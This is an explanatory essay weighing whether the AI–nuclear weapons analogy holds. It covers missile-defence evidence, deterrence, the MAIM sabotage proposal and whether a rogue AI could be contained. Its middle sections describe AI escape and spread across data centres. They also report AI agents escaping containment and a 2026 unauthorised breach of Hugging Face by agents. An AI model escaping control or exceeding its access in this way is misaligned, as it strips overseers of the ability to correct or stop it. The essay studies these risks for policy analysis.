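# AI and the nuclear-weapons analogy: where the comparison fails, and whether an AI out of control could be contained

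## What the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons claims

People who argue about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) often compare it with nuclear weapons. Some use the comparison to argue for treaties and inspectors. Others use it to calm fears that an AI system could escape its developer's control and that nobody would then be able to stop it. They argue that the world has lived for eighty years without a defence against a nuclear strike, so an unstoppable AI should not be a special worry.

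Liron Shapira, who works on the risk of an AI catastrophe, often hears an attitude that *Living with a 50% PDoom* sums up as "we survived nuclear war." Shapira draws the opposite lesson, putting the chance of a nuclear war that throws humanity back to the Stone Age at about 1 percent every year, and thinks most people underrate it. The figure is a guess, but it shows how little our survival so far proves. If the risk were 1 percent each year, independently of other years, the chance of getting through the 81 years from 1945 to 2026 without such a war would be 0.99 to the power of 81, or about 44 percent.

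The reply about nuclear weapons also runs together three claims that need separate evidence:

- AI could do harm on the scale of a nuclear war.
- Once a missile is in the air, or an AI is loose, nobody can defend against it.
- Whatever has kept nuclear weapons in check will keep AI in check too.

Only the claim about keeping AI in check is reassuring. If it is false and the other two claims are true, the world faces another danger like nuclear weapons, but without the restraints that came with them.

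### Who compares AI with nuclear weapons, and how far they go

Most of the well-known comparisons are about the size of the harm. In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of human extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories took no position on defence or restraint. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has gone a little further, predicting that powerful models may soon resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" more than cars or aeroplanes, according to Barron's (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Compares AI Risks to Nuclear Weapons, Proposes Safeguards*). Governments guard nuclear materials such as uranium and plutonium, so his comparison already suggests a remedy.

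Others compare the remedies. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by its chief executive, Sam Altman, with Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities around the world. The new body would inspect and audit any effort to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, that passed a certain threshold. The three also doubted that anyone could prevent superintelligence altogether, because that would take something like a global surveillance regime, and even this might fail. Altman was still proposing an IAEA-like body in February 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI's Altman Says World 'Urgently' Needs AI Regulation* (2026).

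Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work that underlies modern AI, makes the comparison more cautiously. In RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026), he calls AI an international challenge "a bit like nuclear weapons" and asks for institutions, treaties and democratic safeguards.

In Washington, people who want to develop AI faster have used the same comparison. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, finds it throughout government rhetoric. A commission that advises Congress on China recommended racing for advanced AI through a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In February 2025 the US energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons thinks the analogy is misdirecting policy, though she grants that it conveys the danger of leaving enormous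 decisions to single individuals.

Critics attack different claims, and some doubt the harm. Digi.no's *KI er som kjernefysiske våpen* (2026), a Norwegian news report, contrasts the views of Emily Bender, a professor at the University of Washington, and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio. Bender dismisses the warnings as baseless claims about power, which in her view distract from problems the companies are already causing. Asked about one Anthropic employee's estimate of a more than 10 percent risk that AI kills everyone by 2040, Hinton said 10 percent did not seem unreasonable, but that the number is very hard to work out. This is close to Shapira's nuclear guess of 1 percent a year, which adds up to about 13 percent over the 14 years to 2040. Neither figure is based on measurement, and the nuclear one is for an outcome that is terrible but short of extinction.

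*Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security-studies centre at Stanford University, accepts that AI is dangerous but argues that it disrupts global systems in slow, uncertain cascades, as a nuclear winter would, rather than in a sudden all-or-nothing blow. It also argues that picturing such a blow encourages the kind of thinking that made the arms race so dangerous.

Amodei likened selling advanced AI chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, calls comparing graphics chips to atomic bombs "stupid". In Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang says comparing GPUs to atomic bombs is stupid*, he points out that a billion people have Nvidia's graphics chips and that he recommends them to his own family, which he would not do with atomic bombs. Huang has a point about the chip, which is an ingredient and closer to uranium than to a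 warhead, but his argument doesn't address what an AI system built with very many of those chips could do.

The most detailed criticism concerns restraint. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) concede that both technologies need scarce physical inputs, but argue that the important similarities end there. Software is easy to copy, whereas reactors, centrifuges and scientists are hard to move across a border unnoticed. A civilian nuclear programme can do without the steps specific to bomb-making, but an AI system that helps a chemist find a drug might also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. States also have no monopoly on AI. By Klyman and Piliero's count, companies built 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments built two. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* adds that a country either has the bomb or does not, and even a crude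 one changes its standing, whereas the strategic value of AI rises gradually with its performance. If so, inspectors would have no obvious threshold to enforce.

Time is also a problem. Anthropic has noted that the verification regimes for nuclear arms treaties took decades to build and that "we don't have that long," in a passage quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*.

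The claim about defence gets less attention than the other two. Klyman and Piliero make a related point when they write that very little can prevent a model from spreading once its developer has released it openly. But an openly released model spreads because people choose to copy something useful. This does not show that it would be hard to contain an AI that escaped against its developer's wishes while people were trying to remove it.

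### Hatz's review of the research

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history, strategy or regulation for lessons about governing AI. Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, searched two large scholarly databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles and reports, pairing "artificial intelligence" with terms such as "arms control" and "nonproliferation", and then followed up the reference lists. To be included, a work had to be mainly about AI risk or governance and had to use the nuclear case explicitly. Hatz excluded works that discussed the analogy without engaging closely enough with a nuclear case or theory, and works that made no recommendations. These criteria make sense for collecting lessons, but they favour writers who think the nuclear case has lessons to offer. The number of works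 found therefore suggests that the analogy is popular among researchers, but it is weak evidence that the analogy is sound.

The works fall into four problem areas. One group examines the early years of nuclear technology, from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the failed attempts at international control after the war. The philosopher Toby Ord notes that Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, and infers that AI developers cannot rely on secrecy to give them time for safety work. A second group covers international security, including arms races and deterrence. One much-discussed proposal is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a stand-off in which states would threaten to sabotage each other's bids for AI dominance. A third group covers international institutions and agreements. The "IAEA for AI" comes up constantly in this group, and most analyses stress its limits. The fourth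 group covers domestic safety regulation and draws lessons from nuclear power plants on risk thresholds, liability and accident reporting. Hatz finds this group fairly optimistic. None of the four areas addresses what to do about an AI that is already running beyond its developer's reach.

Hatz also collects the differences that these writers name most consistently:

- AI is software, while nuclear weapons depend on physical material.
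- AI is advancing at a speed without precedent.
- Private companies lead its development, where states controlled nuclear technology from early on.
- Monitoring it and verifying an agreement about it are much harder.
- Nothing has produced a shared sense of danger like the one that followed Hiroshima.

Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful without close similarity. Concepts from nuclear strategy, such as deterrence and stability, help people describe exactly how AI differs. Nuclear history also offers warnings. The Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body, failed partly because the Soviet Union saw it as a way to lock in American dominance. A plan for AI that freezes one country's lead could fail for the same reason. Statesmen also once seriously discussed giving up national control of the bomb, which makes people more willing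 to consider equally drastic policies for AI.

This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but it doesn't support the claim that AI will stay in check because nuclear weapons did. Anyone who makes that claim assumes that the mechanism that restrained nuclear weapons will also restrain AI, and Hatz accepts that this kind of direct transfer requires close similarity. Nuclear history is also a single case, as some of the reviewed authors admit, and nobody can rerun it to find out how much was luck.

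### What it means for an AI to be out of control

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on its weights, a very large file of numbers. Developers train the model by passing enormous amounts of data through it and gradually adjusting the weights until the outputs are good. Training a leading model takes a great deal of compute, meaning specialised chips and time on them, but running one copy of the finished model takes far less. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can therefore run the model without having to train it. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and they cannot recall the copies afterwards.

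A model only produces outputs. It becomes an agent when a developer connects it to tools that let it run programs or use websites by itself. RTL Today reports that in July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, without authorisation.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts in ways its developers and users did not intend and that nobody can reliably correct or stop it. Such a system is called a rogue AI. It need not be malicious; an agent that pursues a badly specified task and resists every correction would qualify. An agent that breaks into a company's computers against its developer's intentions would not qualify if the developer can switch it off that afternoon, because the lapse in control is only temporary.

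The word "containment" causes more trouble because people use it in two senses. Bengio uses both within a few sentences in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, delivered in September 2026. When he tells the council that AI agents "escaped their individual containment", he means the restricted environment in which a developer runs an agent, cut off from systems it should not touch. When he calls AI a threat that no member of the council can "contain alone", he means limiting the danger after something has gone wrong. An escape is a failure of containment in the first sense, but whether anyone could then find, limit and remove the AI remains open.

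The answer depends heavily on where the AI is running, and there are three situations to keep apart.

The AI may be on one known site, such as a single data centre whose operator can be reached. People there can revoke its access, stop the servers or cut the power. Or copies may be running on several sites, perhaps under different companies and governments. All of the operators then have to act at nearly the same time, because a copy that survives can be copied again. Or the AI may have spread around the world to an unknown number of machines whose owners may not know it is there, so nobody has a list of what to switch off.

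Nuclear weapons have no equivalent of this range. A missile does not multiply, and its flight lasts well under an hour. An AI needs chips and electricity for as long as it acts, so there is always something to switch off if people can find it before the damage is done.

### The argument in premises

With those terms the reassuring version of the argument can be set out fairly exactly.

1. A nuclear war could kill a large part of humanity, and no defence would reliably stop the missiles. The test record of missile interceptors bears on this.
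2. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, because deterrence, control of materials and locks on the weapons have held. The evidence is the history of the Cold War, near misses included.
3. A rogue AI that nobody could stop would do no more harm than a nuclear war. There is no record to consult here, only estimates like Hinton's and studies of how well power grids, banks and other systems would stand up to an attack.
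4. Similar restraints will hold AI. This depends on whether threats work on AI projects or on an AI itself, whether governments can control chips and weights as they control uranium, and whether anyone has built a working equivalent of the locks on warheads.
5. So the lack of a defence against a rogue AI is no reason for special worry.

Nearly all the weight rests on the fourth premise. Without it, the argument only establishes that people can get used to living in danger.

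Two related positions avoid that premise. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, suggests in *You will be OK* that people should live day to day as if they will be fine, as most did under the threat of nuclear war, because it is best not to dwell on what they can't control. This could be good advice even if the risk were high. *Artificial Intelligence as exit strategy* contains nearly the opposite of the reassuring argument: nuclear weapons already make the world so dangerous that developing AI probably lowers the total risk, because AI could replace the political systems that keep setting human groups against each other. Someone who believes this cannot also be reassured by how well nuclear restraint has worked.

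The alarming version shares some of the same material.

1. A rogue AI could do harm on the scale of a nuclear war. The evidence is the same as for the reassuring estimate of the harm, and just as thin.
2. Once it was loose, nobody could reliably stop it. Tests of whether models can copy themselves and keep running bear on this, and so does experience with shutting down data centres and clearing malicious software off the internet.
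3. The restraints on nuclear weapons act on governments, which can weigh a threat before they launch anything. An AI that is already loose may have nothing that anyone can usefully threaten. This turns on how deterrence works.
4. Sooner or later some developer will lose control of such a system. The incidents of 2026, including the one at Hugging Face, are the closest thing to evidence.
5. So the only real protection is to prevent the loss of control in the first place.

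The two sides disagree about restraint, but both assume that nobody could stop a rogue AI. The reassuring side denies that this matters much, while the alarmed side bases its argument on it. How plausible the assumption is depends on which of the three situations is meant. It is hard to believe of an AI on one known site whose operators have noticed the problem and are willing to shut it down. It is much easier to believe of one that has spread around the world, though that too depends on how many machines could run the model and how quickly people found out. If the assumption holds only in the worst situation, prevention still matters a great deal, but so does noticing an escape early enough to keep the AI on one site.

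## Whether any defence exists against a nuclear strike

The claim that nothing can stop a nuclear attack is nearly as old as the bomb. On 15 November 1945, three months after Hiroshima, President Truman read reporters a statement he had signed with the prime ministers of Britain and Canada, Clement Attlee and Mackenzie King. The three leaders described atomic weapons as a means of destruction "against which there can be no adequate military defense" (transcript, Truman Library, 1945). They also thought that no nation could keep a monopoly on them, and that the only complete protection was to prevent war. They used the lack of a defence to argue for a United Nations commission that would work out how to control the weapons.

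The Yale strategist Bernard Brodie wrote in *The Absolute Weapon* (1946), a collection of essays he edited, that no adequate defence against the atomic bomb existed and that the chances of one ever existing were "exceedingly remote" (reprinted in Arms Control Wonk's *The Well Read Wonk*, 2012). Until then, defenders had reduced the number of bombs that arrived, for example by shooting down bombers, and absorbed the damage from the rest. Brodie reckoned that one to ten atomic bombs could destroy any city in the world, so a city could no longer absorb the damage from those that got through. Admiral Chester Nimitz had pointed out in October 1945 that people had so far found a counter to every weapon, but Brodie thought a counter to this one had to be complete to be worth much.

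Long-range rockets hardly figure in this argument. In *Implications for Military Policy* (1946), his next essay in the book, Brodie wrote that rockets with a range of thousands of miles were still far off. He was thinking of aircraft, which gunners and fighter pilots could shoot down, though the war suggested that even the weaker air force could usually get through if it accepted heavy losses. By "no adequate defence" he meant that a defender could hit most of the attackers and still lose the cities. Brodie proposed relying on the threat of retaliation instead.

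### How a missile flies, and where a defender can hit it

Intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) made the defender's job harder. An ICBM burns its engines for a few minutes, then releases one or more warheads above the atmosphere, which coast to the target. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), in which a panel of physicists and engineers examined whether the United States could stop such missiles, puts the flight from North Korea to Boston, about 11,000 kilometres, at around 40 minutes. The panel deliberately chose an easy case, in which North Korea launches one missile, or ten in quick succession, each with a single warhead that does not manoeuvre. It did not consider the larger and more sophisticated Russian and Chinese forces.

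To stop a missile, the defender fires an interceptor, a rocket carrying a small craft called a kill vehicle. The kill vehicle steers itself into the target and destroys it by the force of the collision.

The earliest opportunity to intercept a missile is the boost phase, while its engines are still burning. The exhaust is bright, and the warheads and decoys are usually still on board, so one hit can stop them all. But the defender has very little time. In the seminar talk *Golden Dome*, Lamb (2026), the physicist who chaired the panel, said the defender needs about 30 seconds to detect the launch, 15 to compute a trajectory and 30 to tell an attack from a test or a satellite launch. The interceptor then needs 45 to 75 seconds to reach the missile. North Korea's solid-fuelled Hwasong-18 burns for about 170 seconds. A missile launched from a submarine could reach an American city after burning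 for only 100 seconds, which would leave the interceptor 25 seconds.

Geography also makes interception harder. An interceptor launched from land, sea or air typically has to start within about 500 kilometres of the point where it would hit the missile. To stop a North Korean missile heading for the American East Coast, a land-based interceptor would have to be based in China or Russia.

Interceptors in orbit avoid that problem, but each one circles the Earth, so at any given moment nearly all of them are too far away to help. The panel estimated that the United States would need at least 1,600 in orbit to have one within reach of a single Hwasong-18, if it fired almost automatically. Giving commanders 30 seconds to decide would raise the number to 3,600. For ten missiles launched together, the figures are about 16,000 and 36,000. These estimates assume that every interceptor works, and they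 leave out Alaska and the northern cities of the mainland.

In the midcourse phase, the warhead coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes, which may give the defender time for more than one attempt. But in a vacuum a foil balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead, as do the spent rocket stage and other debris, so the defender has to work out which object to hit.

The terminal phase begins when the warhead re-enters the atmosphere, about 100 kilometres up, and lasts less than a minute. The air strips away light decoys, but only in the last ten seconds or so. Interceptors therefore have to be close to whatever they protect. One battery might cover a metropolitan area or a military base, but covering a country would take many batteries.

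### Why the attacker has the easier job

An attacker can exploit the midcourse phase in several ways. Aluminised plastic balloons can look like a warhead to radar and infrared sensors. Or the attacker can put the real warhead inside a balloon and release a collection of objects that all look different, so that the defender doesn't know what to look for. The kill vehicle's own sensors are little help, because they detect the objects as points of light about a minute before the collision and can make out their shapes only in the last few seconds.

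Attackers can also blind the radars. According to the panel, a one-megaton explosion 400 kilometres up would create a cloud of electrically charged gas more than 400 kilometres across, and the large tracking radars the American system relies on could not follow objects in or behind it. North Korea has not demonstrated decoys on a long-range missile, but American intelligence agencies expected as early as 1999 that any country would have developed simple ones by the time it tested ICBMs.

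If a missile carrying several warheads survives the boost phase, the defender has to find and hit each warhead separately, and each may have its own decoys. Russia has announced a large new missile, the Sarmat, that can carry many warheads as well as devices to help them get past defences. North Korea is working on putting several warheads on one missile.

Missile defence also costs far more than the missiles it is meant to stop. The panel estimated that a constellation of 5,500 orbiting interceptors, designed to stop ten of North Korea's slower-burning missiles and allow 30 seconds for a decision, would cost $100 billion to $180 billion. An attacker could add one more missile for about $20 million, and the defender would have to spend roughly 1,000 times as much to keep up. Cheaper rockets could cut the cost of the constellation by a factor of ten or more, but a tenfold cut would still leave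 the defender paying about 100 times what the attacker pays. The ratio is less extreme for ground-based interceptors, which cost about $70 million each. American plans call for four or five at every object that might be a warhead, which comes to $280 million to $350 million. That is 14 to 17 times the price of the extra missile, not counting interceptors fired at decoys.

### The American homeland system and its tests

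The United States has one system in service to protect its mainland against ICBMs, Ground-based Midcourse Defense. The system was activated in 2004 and has 44 interceptors in silos, 40 in Alaska and four in California. The Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed*, which supports better defences, concedes that even a moderate attack would overwhelm these interceptors. If four or five are fired at each object, 44 interceptors are enough for eight to eleven objects, so a single missile that released a dozen convincing decoy balloons could exhaust the stock.

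By the American Physical Society's count, the system has destroyed its target in 11 of 20 intercept tests since 1999, or 55 percent. The tests were easier than a war would be. Crews worked from a script, and the organisers timed every successful test so that the sun would light up the target against a dark background. When they included decoys, they made them much brighter or dimmer than the warhead and programmed the interceptor to use the difference. Only two tests used targets with the range of an ICBM. Nobody has tested the system against several missiles at once, and only one test used more than one interceptor, firing two at the same target.

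Part of the reason is that each test costs $200 million to $300 million. The Missile Defense Agency, which runs the programme, also wants successes that will impress adversaries, so it has a reason to keep the tests easy. By comparison, the US Navy test-fires its Trident submarine missile about five times a year.

The Pentagon's own testing office rates the missile defence system more favourably than the physicists do. It concluded that the system, with all its planned sensors and command links in use, has demonstrated that it can defend the United States against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures. The physicists also accept that the full system may provide some capability against one missile or a few with simple decoys, but they doubt that North Korea would attack that way.

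### What several shots at each warhead can achieve

Firing more than one interceptor at a warhead improves the odds of stopping it. If each interceptor hits with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* interceptors hits is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The test record gives *p* = 0.55, so four interceptors stop a warhead with probability 1 − 0.45^4, or about 0.96. In a larger attack, the defender has to stop every warhead, and the chance of stopping all *w* of them is about 0.96^*w*. The table uses the unrounded single-warhead probability.

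| Warheads in the attack | Interceptors needed | Chance of stopping them all | Average number that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 40 | 0.66 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 400 | 0.015 | 4 |

Defending against ten warheads would use up nearly all the interceptors the United States has. Defending against a hundred would take nine times as many as it has, and the chance of losing no city would still be only 1.5 percent.

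Twenty tests are also too few to estimate *p* precisely. A standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.32 to 0.77. Across that range, the chance of stopping all ten warheads rises from about 9 percent to about 97 percent, so the middle row of the table is little more than an illustration.

Nine interceptors per warhead would, on paper, give a better than 90 percent chance of stopping all 100 warheads. The 900 interceptors would cost about $63 billion at today's price, which the United States could afford. But this calculation, like the table, assumes that misses are independent. In practice, they can have a common cause. If the first interceptor misses because of a design flaw shared by every kill vehicle, or because a decoy fools it, the other eight aimed at that warhead will probably miss for the same reason.

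In the extreme case, where all the shots at a given warhead succeed or fail together, extra shots leave the chance of stopping it at 0.55. In an attack of a hundred warheads, about 45 then get through on average instead of four. If a single fault affected the defence against the whole attack, stopping every warhead would be more likely than the table suggests, because the defence would tend to stop everything or nothing, but no government would want to depend on that. The table also assumes that the defender knows which objects are warheads and that interceptors work as well in a war as in scripted tests.

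### The case for a partial defence

The Heritage Foundation's *Missile Defense for the 21st Century* argues that missile defence deters attacks and gives leaders time and options in a crisis. It could do this without being able to stop a hundred warheads. A government with only a few missiles could not be sure that any would arrive, so its threat to fire one would be less credible. Even mediocre interceptors would create this doubt. If each had a 30% chance of hitting, four independent shots would stop a lone warhead about three times in four. The American Physical Society's panel accepted that people may see value in a limited defence but didn't study that question, so its technical findings don't refute the argument.

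Missile defence is of limited value because its uncertainty affects the defender as well as the attacker. A president whose interceptors have a 55 percent success record still cannot act as if the cities were safe, and the attacker has time to build more missiles in response. During the Cold War, worry about the other side's defences was an important reason the United States and the Soviet Union each deployed more than 10,000 strategic warheads. Both accepted limits on their defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, but the United States withdrew in 2002. Russia has since announced a nuclear-powered torpedo and a nuclear-powered cruise missile, both of which would avoid interceptors in space. China appears to be building hundreds of new silos. American missile defence gives both countries a reason to want more weapons, though it is probably not their only motive.

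Supporters of missile defence also point to real interceptions. In April 2024 Iran fired about 120 ballistic missiles at Israel. About half failed on their own, and Israel, the United States and their partners intercepted perhaps 60 to 80 percent of the remaining 60 or so. About ten hit their targets, which included two air bases, and did little damage. In a November 2020 test, an American ship destroyed a target with the range of an ICBM, although the conditions were highly favourable.

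These successes are real, and they are better evidence for missile defence than the claims about the Patriot system in the 1991 Gulf War. The first President Bush called Patriot's record proof that missile defence works, but congressional investigators later found little evidence that it had hit more than a few Iraqi missiles. But the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome* argues that the interceptions over Israel are not evidence that a national shield would work. Iran's missiles flew about 1,000 kilometres at about 3 kilometres per second, while an ICBM covers ten times the distance at more than twice the speed. In addition, several of the interceptors Israel uses work inside the atmosphere, where light decoys are useless.

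The more basic difference, which Brodie noticed in 1946, is that a nuclear attack may do unbearable damage even if most of it is stopped. Israel stopped most of the attack and absorbed the rest, as defenders had always done, but it could do so because the missiles carried ordinary explosives. Lamb calculates that if nine or ten missiles had got through with small nuclear warheads of 10 kilotons each, they could have killed or injured half the population.

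Even a successful conventional defence uses up many interceptors. The war on Iran has used so many American Patriot and THAAD interceptors, which work against shorter-range missiles, that replacing them may delay a national missile defence system, the Congressional Budget Office has warned (Army Times, 2026).

### Golden Dome

The United States is now trying to build a much larger defence. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a shield against missiles from any adversary, including Russia and China. Now called Golden Dome, it would add interceptors in orbit to those on land and at sea. In May 2025 Trump spoke of "forever ending" the missile threat (Moric, *Dome of Delusion*, 2025). The original price was $175 billion, and Trump expected the system to be fully working before January 2029 (Michigan Public, *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion*, 2026).

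Estimates of the cost now differ by a factor of more than six. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, puts it at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) gives about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The two figures cover different periods and probably different systems. The budget office had to invent a design that would meet the president's order, because the Pentagon refused to brief it on the real one. Guetlein says outside estimators misunderstand the plans, but for most of the programme's life they had little chance to learn what the plans were.

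Most of the difference probably comes from the space-based interceptors. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says* reports that the Congressional Budget Office's design has 7,800 satellites to stop up to ten ICBMs launched almost together, as well as some manoeuvring weapons. The number of satellites is between the physicists' estimates for ten slow-burning missiles and for ten fast-burning ones. The budget office expects this layer to take about 70 percent of an acquisition cost of just over $1 trillion, or some $70 billion for each ICBM the layer could handle at one time. Without it, the 20-year cost would fall to $448 billion, Defense One (2026) reports. Guetlein has told Congress that he won't put the orbiting interceptors into production if they prove unaffordable.

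The aims have also become more modest. In September 2026 Guetlein described a first stage, due by 2028, that would connect existing systems and guard against attacks by "rogue" states and against surprise strikes on the country's leaders. A second stage, due by 2035, would depend on technologies such as directed energy, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). Twelve contractors have passed ground tests for the orbiting interceptors, the first of four milestones in a prize competition. Flight tests start in 2027, so nobody yet knows whether the interceptors can hit a missile while its engines are still burning.

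Golden Dome's funding is also uncertain. Congress provided nearly $25 billion in 2025. In November 2026 the programme's deputy director, Marcia Holmes, said that contractors were at work and that the command system had passed its tests "with flying colors", though the Pentagon has released few details of those tests. In the same week, Senate appropriators criticised the administration for requesting $17.1 billion as one-off spending and only $398 million in the regular budget. They offered to add $9.4 billion to the regular sum instead and asked for an independent cost estimate, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026). Guetlein had warned in August that uncertain funding was already putting the programme at risk.

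The budget office's $1.2 trillion design could engage everything a country like North Korea might launch, or a small attack by Russia or China, but with no guarantee of stopping either. WOGX's *Trump's Golden Dome would cost over $1 trillion, CBO projects* reports that a full-scale attack by a major power would probably overwhelm it.

The 1945 claim that no defence exists is true of a large strike by a major power. Nobody has a defence that would prevent such a strike from destroying cities, and nobody is close to building one. The United States does have a defence that might well work against one or two simple missiles, although it would be reckless to count on it. This limited defence does not refute the argument that people can live with an unstoppable AI because they already live with unstoppable missiles, since that argument needs the claim to be true only of large strikes.

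The failure of nuclear defence doesn't mean a rogue AI would be unstoppable. Nuclear defence fails largely because one warhead can destroy a city and nobody can make a city withstand it. People who defend computers can at least patch the software before an attack, though that may not be enough to hold out against an AI.

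## Whether deterrence works on AI projects or on an AI itself

Brodie's answer to the lack of a defence was to threaten retaliation, and the nuclear powers have relied on that threat ever since. Strategists call it deterrence by punishment. The attacker could still attack, but expects to lose more than it would gain. In the simplest version, an actor that expects to gain *G* from an attack holds back when

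*p* × *C* > *G*

where *p* is the chance of retaliation and *C* is what the retaliation would cost the attacker. Nuclear weapons make *C* so large that *p* can be small. If losing its main cities would cost a government a hundred times what it hoped to win, even a 2 percent chance of retaliation should stop it.

Deterrence by denial instead reduces *G* by making the attack likely to fail. The usual example is arming an ally against invasion. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), contrasts this with threatening economic sanctions, which would hurt the invader even if the invasion succeeded.

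Deterrence by punishment needs several things:

- The defender can tell who attacked.
- The attacker has something it fears to lose.
- The defender can still retaliate after the attack.
- Both sides can see the line that the attacker must not cross.
- Someone on the attacking side is making a decision and takes the threat into account.

Nuclear powers want a second-strike capability, which is the ability to retaliate after being attacked. A government that could destroy all its enemy's missiles on the ground would have little to fear, so the enemy hides some of them in submarines and on mobile launchers. Suppose an attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, independently of the others. On average five survive, and the chance that none does is only about 0.6 percent. Missile defence fails for the same reason, because a few missiles in a large attack are likely to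 get through, but in that case the odds favour the attacker.

Nuclear attacks are unusually well suited to deterrence. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney point out that a launch is unmistakable, that the target can see the missiles coming and knows who sent them, and that the attacker cannot intercept the retaliatory strike. The weapons are also inert, so a government can keep them for decades with little risk that they will launch themselves.

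### How MAIM would work

The best-known attempt to apply deterrence to AI is MAIM, the stand-off in which states threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed it in 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. They argue that a state that alone had superintelligence could develop new weapons much faster than its rivals, and might even find a way around their nuclear deterrents. The rivals could not trust a promise that it would never use this advantage, and they would be in danger anyway if the state lost control of the system. Either way, they have a reason to stop the project before it is finished.

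Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves and each generation designs the next. They argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a recursion could turn a lead of a few months into one that nobody could close. It would also make a loss of control more likely, because people would supervise very little of the work. Hendrycks's example of a red line is thousands of AIs doing fully automated research. He expects a recursion to take months, which would give rivals time to notice it and interfere.

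The rivals would climb an escalation ladder. They might first degrade a training run covertly, then launch open cyberattacks, then attack data centres physically, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, adds assassinations of leading researchers and, at the top, nuclear explosions high above the target country, which would damage electronics over a wide area. Escalating gradually gives the other side a chance to back down and lets the rivals see whether milder measures have worked.

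Hendrycks and Khoja think states could carry out these threats today. The most advanced projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres that are hard to put underground because they are so large and hot. Security at most AI companies is lax. The supply chain for the best chips is so fragile that a powerful state could block it for months or years.

To keep the stand-off stable, states would tell each other which AI activities they could not tolerate and how they would respond. They would accept inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from data centres running consumer services, and would build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill few people. They would also avoid hardening their projects in ways that looked like a bid for dominance, because rivals cannot deter a project they cannot sabotage. Delaney suggests that someone who favours MAIM might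 even want AI companies to stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals could see what they were doing. That would be a serious risk, since weaknesses that let rivals see in could also let someone steal the weights.

MAIM takes its name from mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stand-off, but resembles it fairly loosely. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on the threat of acting first, which Hendrycks and Khoja compare with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. It is therefore mostly deterrence by denial. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, of the research organisation RAND, argues that peace lasted during the Cold War because neither side could gain by striking first, while MAIM would keep both sides ready to do so.

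### A line that is hard to see

Iskander Rehman, also of RAND, writing for the Modern War Institute, argues that the first superintelligence would be much harder to detect than the first Soviet atomic test. He recounts that American and British weather aircraft picked up radioactive traces of that secret 1949 test on paper filters, and even then some senior officials in Washington did not want to believe it. A superintelligence would leave no such traces, and people might not agree that it existed until some time after it appeared.

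Spies can count chips and data centres, but these show only part of what a project can do. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. DeepSeek had used much less hardware than its American competitors, partly because of better algorithms, which satellites cannot detect. If American spies missed a real bid for superintelligence, the United States might not get another chance to stop it. The opposite mistake is also possible. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud computing service, the United States might take this for a bid for superintelligence and sabotage it. A government that expects its rival to make that mistake has a reason to attack first.

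Even an inspector inside the laboratory would have trouble judging how close a project was to a recursion. A developer that trains a model to be a better programmer will probably also make it better at AI research, without intending to. MIRI notes that models keep gaining abilities after training as developers give them new tools, and that developers cannot predict how far this will go. A state could therefore approach a recursion in small steps, none of them big enough to justify an attack. By the time thousands of automated researchers are at work, very little time may be left to respond.

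In October 2026, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung wrote in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that coding agents had taken on a crucial role in AI engineering, and that this was arguably an early stage of AI improving itself. Mazarr finds that neither the United States nor China yet seems to think in terms of a sudden strategic defeat.

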